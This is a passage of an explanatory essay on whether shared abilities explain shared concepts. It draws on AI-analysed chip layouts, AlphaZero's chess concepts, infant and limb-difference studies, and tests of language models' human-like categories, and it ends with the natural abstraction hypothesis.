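Radio engineers also use only a small share of the possible designs. The chips that send and receive signals in phones and car radars contain shaped pieces of metal that guide and adjust the signal. According to *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026), designers traditionally build these from textbook templates made up of inductors, capacitors, resistors and transmission lines. Kaushik Sengupta describes designers who work this way as "limited to the human imagination" (Princeton University, 2025).

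In the newer approach, a program divides the area into small tiles and decides which ones to fill with metal. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a version by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California that uses up to seven layers of metal. A single component can have 10³²⁴ layouts. The program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result and keeps the change if performance improves.

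The program produces only layouts that existing factories can make, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips with its standard processes. A human designer could therefore have drawn any of these layouts and ordered the same chip. The layouts look like QR codes, and some outperform conventional designs. Chenna says "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, who has designed such chips for almost 30 years, can't explain it either.

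Designers' concepts may be able to describe a layout that designers cannot yet explain. Zhou and Sengupta tested this on simpler, single-layer designs. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, a text version of each grid and some facts about how simple shapes of metal behave. The model had to describe each layout as an ordinary circuit and predict its response at several frequencies, without a calculator or other tools.

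The model traced the signal paths correctly in all 22 layouts. For the eight designed by a genetic algorithm, its predictions had an average error of 0.30, where 0 is perfect and a fixed guess scores 0.76. The predicted curves had roughly the right shape but were about 16 per cent too low in frequency. Most of the error came from the circuit descriptions, not from the model's arithmetic.

Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had missed their targets. It could change at most twelve tiles in each and request five simulations. It improved all seven, and five met their targets. In one design, a block of metal was connected only to ground, and the model identified it as one plate of a capacitor. The model changed two tiles to connect the block to the signal path instead. It predicted that the signal loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

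Zhou and Sengupta did not check how well random edits would have done with the same number of simulations. Still, the model's first edits improved every design before it had received any feedback on them, which is hard to explain by trial and error.

Familiar concepts thus describe these strange-looking layouts fairly well. The model did even better on five grids that a program had filled at random, with an average error of 0.15. Inductors and capacitors therefore seem to be useful categories for patterns of metal in general, including ones that nobody designed, as we would expect from the natural abstraction hypothesis. This support for the hypothesis is limited, though, because the model had learned from human writing and was told to reason about circuits. A machine without that training or those instructions might choose different categories. Chenna and Hashemi's multi-layer designs may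 also be harder to describe.

The way each search tested its candidates may explain why a circuit diagram works better for the wireless designs than it did for Thompson's chip. The wireless designs came from searches that relied on simulation, so they could exploit only the physics engineers had put into the simulator. Thompson's algorithm tested every candidate on the chip itself, where it could also exploit effects that digital engineers leave out.

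### How researchers extracted AlphaZero's concepts

The rules of chess fix the legal moves, so every player has the same available repertoire. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules and learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although the program was never trained on human games. People and the program evidently arrived at some of the same categories independently. The repertoire hypothesis predicts this, since both had the same moves and the same rules for winning, but the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts it too.

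The overlap may depend on where in a network researchers look. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien. However, a network might also drop a concept from its later layers because it has already used that concept to choose a move.

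Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers treat a concept as a direction in that space. The further a position lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept applies to it.

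To find such directions, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position with one that it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ be the list of numbers for a position in the preferred continuation and z⁻ the list for the corresponding position in the rejected one. The method looks for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for every such pair, which means that the preferred positions always lie further along v. Many directions may satisfy this, so the method favours those that use few of the network's numbers. The direction then stands for something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternative, even if nobody can yet say what that is.

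Most directions found in this way would be of no use to a chess player, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept. They kept the concept only if this student network then chose better moves in other positions where the concept applies.
- **Novelty.** They compared the network's activity on human games with its activity on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did.

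They then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters. Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. The players received examples but no definitions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first. Four players are too few to show how much such teaching would help others, and some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

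### How deep was the difference?

The grandmasters could make the same moves in the last round as in the first. If they learned new categories, they learned them from examples alone, so a limited set of moves can't explain why they lacked those categories before.

Jaynes's argon example illustrates a deeper difference than the one between AlphaZero and a grandmaster. Before anyone had Whifnium, no set of examples could have taught a scientist to tell A1 from A2, because nothing the scientist could see or do distinguished them. AlphaZero and a grandmaster can group chess positions differently, but both can see the whole position, so each has access to everything needed to learn the other's grouping.

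The grandmasters' success is evidence that people can learn the concepts they were shown, but it is little evidence about AlphaZero's other concepts. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that their student network could not learn, and some of those might be beyond people as well. The student was another version of AlphaZero, so a person might not be able to learn every concept that it could.

Choosing the same move also doesn't prove that the players had learned the same category. A grandmaster might have concluded only that AlphaZero often plays quiet moves, or that it gives up pieces more readily than people do, and used that to find more of its moves. Testing the players on new positions makes memorisation unlikely, but players who group positions differently can still choose the same move in a dozen puzzles. A stricter test would use positions where the suspected rule of thumb and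 AlphaZero's concept lead to different moves.

### Search, experience and goals

If the available moves do not explain the difference, the amount each player can calculate may do so. With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and these categories are the same for everyone. A player who could always tell which applied would need no other concepts to choose a move that preserves the best possible result. But there are far too many positions for people or AlphaZero to work this out in general. Concepts such as king safety substitute for that calculation, and the best substitute depends on how much a player can calculate.

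AlphaZero can examine tens of thousands of positions a second, whereas a grandmaster looks at a few continuations in detail. A concept whose benefit appears only after a long, precise sequence of moves may therefore be useful to AlphaZero but risky for a person. AlphaZero also trained by playing tens of millions of games against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime, without human opinions about which moves look wrong. People learn chess from books and teachers, which saves them from rediscovering everything but also teaches them which moves to ignore. A strong player seriously considers only a handful of the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position.

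These explanations are hard to separate because AlphaZero differs from human players in all of these respects. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that experience and inherited habits account for part of the difference, since a few examples did not make the players better at calculating. Schut and colleagues' student network also suggests this, because it had the same structure and available moves as its teacher but lacked the concept until it was trained on the right positions.

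AlphaZero's goal differs from a human player's more than it seems to. AlphaZero learned to get the best result against an opponent as strong as itself. Human players also want to win, but they have to manage a clock and may prefer a slightly worse position that they understand, or one in which their opponent is likely to make a mistake.

For Thompson's circuit, the difference in goals may matter even more. He scored circuits on their performance in one corner of one chip, at whatever temperature the laboratory happened to be. Engineers want a design that works on every copy of a chip, in winter and summer, so they sensibly ignore effects that vary from one copy to the next. Thompson planned to score future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. A circuit could then succeed only by relying on properties that all the chips share. Digital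 engineers' categories describe many of those properties, so a search with the engineers' goal might produce circuits that fit those categories better, even if it could still try every string of bits.

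## Infants, adults and people born without hands: do shared abilities explain shared concepts?

AlphaZero and the grandmasters could make the same moves but had some different concepts. People allow the opposite comparison, because their abilities differ. Babies can't pick anything up for the first few months, and some people are born without hands. If concepts depend on abilities, both groups should categorize some things differently from everyone else.

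For humans, the repertoire hypothesis is that people share concepts because they have similar bodies, and therefore similar intervention repertoires. It has four main rivals:

- People have similar senses, so they notice the same differences.
- People have similar needs, such as food and warmth, so they care about the same effects.
- People learn from each other, through language, which things belong together.
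- The world favours certain concepts whatever body or needs a mind has, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds.

Typical adults share abilities, senses, needs, language and surroundings, so comparing them can't show whether the shared abilities explain their shared concepts. A better test would vary what people can do and keep the rest the same.

### How actions might turn into concepts

The philosopher Gottfried Vosgerau (2024), in *Ecological Empiricism*, describes how a body could give rise to concepts. He starts from *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an object makes possible for a particular creature. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to an elephant. Gibson thought people perceive affordances directly. Vosgerau objects that a paper chair can look like a wooden one, and so seem to afford sitting when it doesn't. He thinks people have to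 learn affordances, in three steps.

1. A baby waves its arm without meaning to, hits a wall and feels pressure. After many such accidents, it has learned which movements go with which sensations.
2. The baby learns how things that stop its arm usually look, so it can tell by sight that something is probably solid.
3. The child stops paying attention to its own movement and treats what remains as a property of the object. "I can bump into this" has become the concept "solid".

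On this view, which Vosgerau calls *ecological empiricism*, natural properties are those that people discover by interacting with things. A property is more natural the more reliably an action is followed by its result. Being able to pierce things is more natural than being a fork, because what counts as a fork depends partly on convention. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue", which means green until a certain date and blue afterwards, is not natural at all, because no action reveals it.

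Vosgerau adds that human actions and experiences may be so similar that people can ignore the part their own bodies play, which would make concepts easy to share. He calls this pure speculation.

### Mittens that pick up toys

Babies usually begin to reach for and grasp things between four and six months of age. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants’ perception of others’ actions*, gave three-month-olds a version of this ability early. They put Velcro-covered mittens on the infants' hands and placed a small ball and a teddy bear, also fitted with Velcro, in front of them. For 200 seconds, an infant could pick up a toy just by swiping at it.

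The experiment tested how infants group other people's actions. Each infant watched an actor in a similar mitten reach repeatedly for one of two toys, for example a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right, until the infant looked only half as long as at first. The experimenters then swapped the toys and showed two new reaches. In one, the actor reached left as before but took the bear. In the other, she reached right and took the ball. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them, so looking times can show whether the toy or the direction matters more to an infant in grouping reaches.

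Of the 15 infants who used the mittens before watching the actor, 11 looked longer when she took a different toy, compared with only 4 of the 15 who watched first. In the mittens-first group, infants who spent more time touching the toys while looking at them reacted more strongly to the change of toy (a correlation of 0.57). Time spent just looking at the toys, or handling them without mittens, made no clear difference.

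These are small groups, and another 17 infants cried too much to finish. Sommerville and colleagues also point out that the infants may have learned only that such mittens pick up toys, which they could have learned by watching. Gerson and Woodward tested this in *Learning from their own actions* by comparing 30 infants who acted with 30 who only observed, and found that only acting had an effect. But the effect disappeared when the infants watched someone reach for toys that differed from those in the training. The infants seem to have learned something about particular toys rather than a general concept of a goal.

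*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed 17 later studies that used such mittens. Six studies with separate groups of infants found that training changed how infants perceived other people's actions, which is good support for the original result. The evidence that training improves infants' own reaching was much weaker. Some studies found an immediate improvement, one found a delayed improvement on a different measure, and others found none.

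A larger study found that practice with sticky mittens gave infants no extra improvement in reaching. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of practice with the mittens (about 90 minutes in total), two weeks of watching a parent move the toys, or no training. By the end, infants in all three groups reached more often, in an average of four of eight trials, up from two and a half. The team also tested how the infants perceived other people's actions, but left those results for a later report.

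If the mittens do not make infants better at reaching, greater skill can't explain the change in their perception. The repertoire hypothesis could still explain it, because a clumsy swipe with the mittens on moves a toy, which gives the infant a new intervention even if its arm movements stay the same. However, a toy that sticks to a hand is also interesting to look at, so the training may only draw attention to toys. Van den Berg and Gredebäck list several such explanations and conclude that nobody yet knows which is right.

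Infants also have other ways to understand actions. In 2019 Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke found that, without any training, infants too young to reach expect other people to reach efficiently. In a combined analysis with earlier experiments, the effect was larger in infants who had used sticky mittens. *Goal representation in the infant brain* reports brain responses showing that infants can register the goals of actions they could not perform.

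In ordinary life, the experience of acting is difficult to separate from the experience of watching. According to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, infants look ahead to the object a hand is about to grasp from about seven months of age, but do this for a mechanical claw only some months later. This could be because infants have hands themselves or because they have seen far more hands than claws. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* notes that recent theories give a role to both an infant's own actions and visible cues, such as an object that moves by itself.

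*Infant action understanding* reports that infants who had practised using a cane were more likely to copy the goal of an adult's tool use. Acting seems to help infants understand what other people are doing, perhaps earlier than they otherwise would, but their understanding does not depend on it entirely.

### Objects smaller and larger than a person

Adults can't easily change their bodies, but they can imagine different ones. In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures of 24 everyday objects and asked which ones allowed each of 14 actions, such as sitting or grasping. Each object's profile was the percentage of people who thought it allowed each action.

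Feng and colleagues sorted the objects into groups by size, with averages from 17 centimetres to 53 metres, and compared the profiles of neighbouring groups. Most neighbours had similar profiles, with correlations above 0.45, but the correlation was about zero between the groups averaging 77 and 146 centimetres. People mostly chose actions such as grasping, holding and throwing for the smaller objects, and sitting or standing for the larger ones. The boundary lay at roughly a metre, within the range of human body sizes.

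To find out whether this was a coincidence, the researchers asked new participants to imagine being as small as a cat or as large as an elephant. The boundary moved down by one size group for participants who imagined being cat-sized. It seemed to move up for those who imagined being elephant-sized, but this shift was not statistically significant.

The result gives the repertoire hypothesis only limited support. The participants had to say which actions were possible, so their answers were bound to depend on a body, and a different list of actions might have moved the boundary. It does not show that "furniture" or "animal" would mean something else to a person the size of a cat. The participants could also work out how a cat would sort objects without ever having had a cat's abilities, so a person's own repertoire does not determine which categories that person can use.

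Feng and colleagues put the same questions to language models, using words instead of pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, showed a drop at the same object size as people, but a smaller one. In both models, the drop was significant compared with smaller objects but not compared with larger ones. Two older and smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no such boundary. A system can therefore learn at least part of this division from text alone. This supports the shared-language explanation, but people with human bodies wrote the text, so it may contain information about what those bodies can do.

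The researchers also scanned the brains of 12 people while they judged whether actions suited a bottle, a football, a bed and a piano. In two brain regions, activity depended on whether the action suited the object, but only for the bottle and the football. Feng and colleagues conclude that the brain represents affordances only for objects within the range of body size. That is a bold conclusion to draw from four objects, especially since people know they can sit on a bed. *eLife*'s editors called the findings valuable but the evidence "incomplete".

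### People born without hands

According to *motor simulation*, an influential theory of how people understand each other's actions, someone who sees another person wave recognises the wave by silently imitating it, using the same parts of the brain that would control their own arm. If the theory is right, people born without arms should find arm movements harder to recognise, because they have never controlled an arm.

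In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested five people born without hands and found that they perceived and interpreted hand actions about as well as others. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs.

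In one test, participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in longer and longer clips until they recognised each action. In a second test, they saw only 12 moving dots, which marked an actor's head and main joints. In a third, they saw the arm actions from the dot displays as ordinary videos.

| Test | People born without arms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Clips needed to recognise a mimed arm action (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
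| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions in ordinary videos, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The medians for the dots leave out one person who was also born without legs. That person did worse than the comparison group with both kinds of action.

People born without arms therefore recognised ordinary arm actions perfectly well, but had more trouble when the display contained very little information. In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded from two people's good scores that vision alone was enough to recognise actions even from the dots. They now think that imitation helps when ordinary recognition fails, for example by keeping a movement in memory for longer. A person's own abilities do affect how easily they recognise an action, but this gives no reason to think that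 people born without arms have a different concept of playing the guitar.

Studies using pictures of hands give more mixed evidence. In a common task, people decide whether a picture shows a left or a right hand. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that they take longer when the position would be awkward for their own hand, which researchers took as evidence that they imagine moving it. But *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms who was as fast and accurate as other people and also slowed down for the awkward positions. He had never moved a hand, so the delay doesn't prove that someone is imagining the movement.

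By contrast, *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020) found that people born with one hand made more errors in this task than two-handed people or people who had lost a hand later. People born with one hand have never controlled the missing hand or seen it from their own point of view, and either lack could explain the errors.

*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth recognise expressions efficiently. They may have compensated by developing unusually good visual skills, and people born without arms may have done the same. Vannuscorps and Caramazza consider this unlikely for arm actions, because people born without arms use the same brain network as others.

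### The brain area for hands and tools

Hands and tools look different, but one area of the visual cortex specialises in both. According to the Harvard Gazette (2017), this area has strong connections to a network that controls tool use, which suggests that the brain groups hands with tools because people use them together. The category seems clearly to be based on action. Do people need to use tools with their hands to develop this category?

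Ella Striem-Amit, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza scanned people born without hands and found the typical overlap between brain responses to hands and to tools. In the summary of the study in Bownds (2017), *Our brains have an innate knowledge of tools*, they add that people born blind also show the usual specialisation. So neither handling tools nor seeing them seems essential for it to develop. Other specialised areas do depend on experience. The area for letters, for example, develops only in people who learn to read.

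Striem-Amit suggests in Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017) that the area for hands and tools may develop without any experience. If so, natural selection could have favoured brains that group hands with tools because our ancestors used the two together. The repertoire hypothesis would then be true of the species, but we could infer little from it about what any individual has to be able to do. It would also be hard to test, because a test would require a human lineage that evolved without hands.

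These studies have a further limitation as tests of the repertoire hypothesis, because people born without hands can still change most of the things that other people change. Many use tools with their feet. Someone who pours a drink with a foot makes a different movement from someone who uses a hand, but the intervention on the cup is the same. Some of the eight people in Vannuscorps and Caramazza's study had fingers, and one had working hands attached just below the shoulders. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people need to make a particular movement to have a concept of it, but weaker evidence against the idea that they need to be able to bring about a particular change.

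Vosgerau's account can also accommodate people born without hands, because a child can use an elbow, a foot or its head to find out that a wall is solid.

### Star machines and empowerment

A more direct way to test the role of control is to give people something new to control. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, did this with imaginary machines that make stars. They wanted to know whether people look for *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens. Computer scientists define it as

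empowerment = the maximum of H(outcome) − H(outcome | action),

where H(outcome) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows which action the agent will take, and H(outcome | action) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information* between action and outcome. The maximum is over how often the agent takes each action.

A light switch gives one bit of empowerment, because it offers a choice between two outcomes. A dial with eight reliable levels of brightness gives three bits. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives none, however many levels it has.

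In the first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched a narrator drop stars into three machines. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. One always produced the same size of star, another produced sizes at random, and in the remaining one, the size of the star matched the slot. If someone uses the slots equally often and the random sizes are equally likely, the uncertainties in bits are:

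| Machine | Before the choice of slot | After the choice of slot | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

When participants were then asked to make an extra-small star, 81 per cent of adults and 46 per cent of children chose the new extra-small slot on the machine whose sizes matched its slots. They also tended to use this machine to make hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. Asked which machine they would keep for work, 75 per cent of adults and 49 per cent of children picked it. For play, most adults still wanted it, but the children's choices were split about evenly among the three machines.

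The second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, resembles the box with two levers. On one machine, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other it was the reverse. This time the participants operated the machines themselves. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the one that controlled size. For brighter things, 71 per cent of children and 88 per cent of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. People could therefore ignore an obvious difference between stars when they had no control over it.

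The repertoire hypothesis would predict this about which differences people attend to. But the participants already had the concepts of size and brightness, and the experimenters told them which one to change. The studies show that control guides how people use categories, but not whether it creates them.

Yiu and colleagues also review evidence that an interest in control begins early. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier used a ribbon to connect a mobile to three-month-olds' feet, and the infants soon learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar experiments, infants kept up such actions even once they only glanced at the result. They also smiled at effects they had caused, but not at the same effects when these happened regardless of what they did.

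Slightly older children learn from what other people do. Suppose a two-year-old sees someone push a toy car into a block, which makes a light come on. If asked to turn on the light, the child will push the car into the block. If the car had moved by itself, the child would look towards the light when the car hit the block, but would not try pushing the car. Children can't reliably work out what to do from such a correlation alone until they are about four. A two-year-old therefore seems to need to see an intervention, but someone else can make it.

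### One person's abilities and a community's

Once children can learn from other people's interventions, their own abilities no longer limit which causes they can discover. Most people who know that LDL causes heart attacks could not measure or lower it by themselves. They have the concept because chemists measured LDL, doctors lowered it, and other people explained the results. For concepts like this, the relevant interventions are those a whole community can perform, and most of its members can perform only a few of them.

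Vosgerau's account of measurement helps explain how people with different bodies can share such concepts. He regards measuring as a complicated action that scientists design to make the result depend as reliably as possible on the object. A thermometer gives the same reading whether someone places it in an oven with a hand or a foot. Vosgerau considers measurable properties the most natural for describing the world, and properties that people discover through simple movements, such as hardness, the most natural for human thinking. If he is right, differences between bodies should affect the concepts "hard" or "seat" more than "temperature".

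The evidence suggests that people's own abilities play a modest role in how they understand actions and objects. These abilities may help infants see what others are trying to do, they affect which objects people see as things to pick up or sit on, and they help adults recognise movements from very little information. But people born without arms understand a mimed guitar solo as well as anyone else, and their own abilities do not explain this.

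What a community can do can explain more than what an individual can do, but it is harder to test. People born without hands grow up among people who have them, speak the same language, and have much the same senses and needs. The shared language, senses or needs could therefore also explain why they have a typical understanding of hand actions. A fair test would compare communities that can do different things but are otherwise alike, and such communities are hard to find.

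Striem-Amit described to Medical Xpress a smaller test that nobody had yet tried. The relatives of people born without hands have often seen someone use tools with their feet, but have not done so themselves. If the relatives' brains grouped feet with tools more than other people's do, that would suggest that seeing what others can do is enough to change a category.

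## Language models: human-like concepts without a human body

A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Unlike people born without hands, it has no body at all, and it learns about the world mostly from that text. By itself it can only produce more text, although developers now let many models run programs and operate software. If an agent's concepts depended on its own abilities, a language model's concepts should differ greatly from ours, especially for things that people know through movement.

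### Rating words by sense and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this with two questionnaires that thousands of people had already answered. In one, people rated general qualities of a word's meaning, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete it is. In the other, they rated how much they experience what the word refers to through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions about roughly 4,400 words.

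People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers first measured how closely pairs of people agreed. They then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less closely than people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which the model's agreement was not significantly lower.

| Type of question | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
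| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movements | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Agreement was weakest for movements, as the repertoire hypothesis predicts. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about hands and arms somewhat better than they agreed with each other. A model can do this just by learning the average opinion, because each person's ratings vary partly by chance. GPT-4's correlation with the average human ratings was 0.66 for hands and arms and 0.93 for how good or bad a word's meaning is.

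GPT-3.5 fell well short of human agreement about hands and arms. GPT-4 did better, although it has no body either. One known difference between the models is that GPT-4 also learned from images. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most on the qualities most closely related to vision. Closeness to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in its gains, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. OpenAI and Google have not published enough about these models to rule out other causes.

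Xu and colleagues suggest that movements may have been hardest either because people rarely describe them in writing or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Only the second explanation would support the repertoire hypothesis.

Later work suggests that some of the gap comes from how models answer. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. For 1,572 test words, they measured how far apart each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's ratings. The training raised the correlation between the two sets of distances from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model still had no body.

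Another version was trained only on Dutch ratings for the senses, yet the correlation between its English movement ratings and people's still rose from 0.11 to 0.35. The model may already have contained information about movement that its first answers did not show, or it may have inferred movements from the senses, since people usually handle the things they touch. Before the extra training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though the model can process images. Ratings given without the extra training therefore seem to be a poor guide to the information a model contains.

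The gap has not disappeared in newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people had listed properties of concepts. For abstract concepts, the properties the models listed consistently referred to different kinds of experience from those people listed. The study also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to senses and movements, internal states and social life, so a model can evidently represent such information without using it as people do.

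Ratings also have a basic weakness as a test of a model's own categories, because a model might know how people experience a word without grouping things as people do. A botanist can likewise know which ultraviolet patterns attract bees without sorting flowers by those patterns. When Xu and colleagues used the original wording, "to what extent do you experience", the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked what human beings experience instead.

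### Which object is the odd one out?

Letting a model choose its own basis for comparison is more informative. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects. Given a cow, a lion and a milk jug, for example, someone who thinks of animals will pick the jug, while someone who thinks of farms will pick the lion.

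The objects came from a collection of 1,854 everyday things, which can form 1.06 billion trios. Du and colleagues used the 4.7 million trios that 12,340 people had already judged from pictures. Gemini Pro Vision also received pictures, but ChatGPT-3.5 received only written descriptions.

The researchers then looked for 66 properties that could explain each participant's choices, the number that earlier work had found for people. Every object receives a score of zero or more on each property. The similarity s of two objects is the sum, over all properties, of the product of their scores. For objects i, j and k, the method assumes that

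P(k is the odd one out) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)],

so k is more likely to be the odd one out if i and j are very similar. Nobody tells the method what the properties are. It finds the scores that best predict the choices, and people then name each property by looking at the objects that score highest.

| | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted correctly (33.3% by chance) | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
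| Best possible prediction, given inconsistent choices | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| Properties that match a human one | – | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |

The models share much of the human arrangement of objects, including broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles. However, Du and colleagues counted two properties as matching if their correlation was above 0.4. At that level, one property explains only 16 per cent of the variation in the other, so matching properties can still differ considerably.

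Some of the differences resemble splitting. ChatGPT had separate properties for wild animals and livestock, and for fruits and vegetables, where people tended to use broader ones. It did not need a wider repertoire of interventions to make these divisions, since it cannot physically act on any of these things and English already has words for them. Gemini also combined parts of two human properties, "animal-related" and "disgusting", into a property for insects. This is closer to cutting across, although the term fits only loosely because an object can score on several properties at once.

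The human properties that Du and colleagues list as missing from the models include red, white, black, tubular and curved. These all concern how things look, whereas under the repertoire hypothesis we would expect the missing properties to concern how people handle things. ChatGPT's descriptions covered kinds of object rather than particular photographs, so it often could not know an object's colour. Gemini saw the photographs but still had no property for a specific colour, so missing input cannot fully explain the gaps.

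A model can learn much of this arrangement without pictures. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of LLaMA3-70B, which learned from text, to predict people's choices among pictures. The predictions were less accurate than 67.7 per cent, the highest accuracy possible given how often people disagree with one another.

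### A network that learned words by acting

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) took the opposite approach, using a network that learned words only by learning to act on them. Their agent moves around a small simulated grid containing coloured balls, boxes and keys. It has six actions: turning left, turning right, going forward, picking up, dropping and opening. It sees the nearby squares and receives an instruction such as "pick up the blue key".

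There are 108 instructions, one for each combination of six verb phrases, three kinds of object and six colours. The network learned by copying 10,000 demonstrations from a program that could already carry out every instruction. It eventually succeeded at about 85 per cent of tasks that involved approaching or picking up an object, and up to 95 per cent of those that involved moving away from one.

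To compare this network with a language model, Milano and Nolfi listed the 15 instructions that each system represented as most similar to a given instruction, then measured the share that appeared in both lists (*precision@15*). They report values of 0.70 to 0.73 for three language models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) and for BLIP, which learned from images and captions, though their detailed results are slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.70. Chance would give about 0.14, and the three language models scored 0.83 to 0.93 when compared with each other.

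The agreement looks coarser when the lists are shorter. Suppose that two systems agreed on a pool of 21 similar instructions for each instruction, but ranked the instructions in that pool at random. Lists of length k would then overlap by k/21 on average, which is very close to what Milano and Nolfi found for Llama:

| Length of each list | Overlap with Llama | Random ranking within a shared pool of 21 |
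|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 24% |
| 10 | 47% | 48% |
| 15 | 70% | 71% |

Each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others, and its colour with another 17. Much of the agreement could therefore arise if both systems mainly grouped instructions by one shared word. Milano and Nolfi compared their results with random numbers, but that comparison cannot rule this out.

The agent also has only six actions, all of which people can perform. People chose the objects, the colours, the tasks and the words, and part of the network had already learned to classify photographs by human labels. The experiment suggests that acting and reading can lead to a similar rough arrangement of instructions once people have chosen what the agent can act on. Milano and Nolfi caution that they used simple instructions in a single simplified environment.

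### Why different minds might share concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect agents with different bodies to form similar concepts. John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who proposed it, starts from the observation that few of a system's details affect things far away. In a litre of gas, the molecules collide so often that the exact position of any one of them soon has no traceable effect outside the container. Someone predicting how the gas will affect a distant object needs only a few quantities, such as the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules. They need much the same quantities whichever distant object they choose, so an engineer, an alien and an AI system should all find those quantities useful.

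Wentworth found a similar pattern in simulated networks of randomly connected variables. Two distant regions contained 110 variables each, but about three to ten numbers captured nearly all the information in one region about the other.

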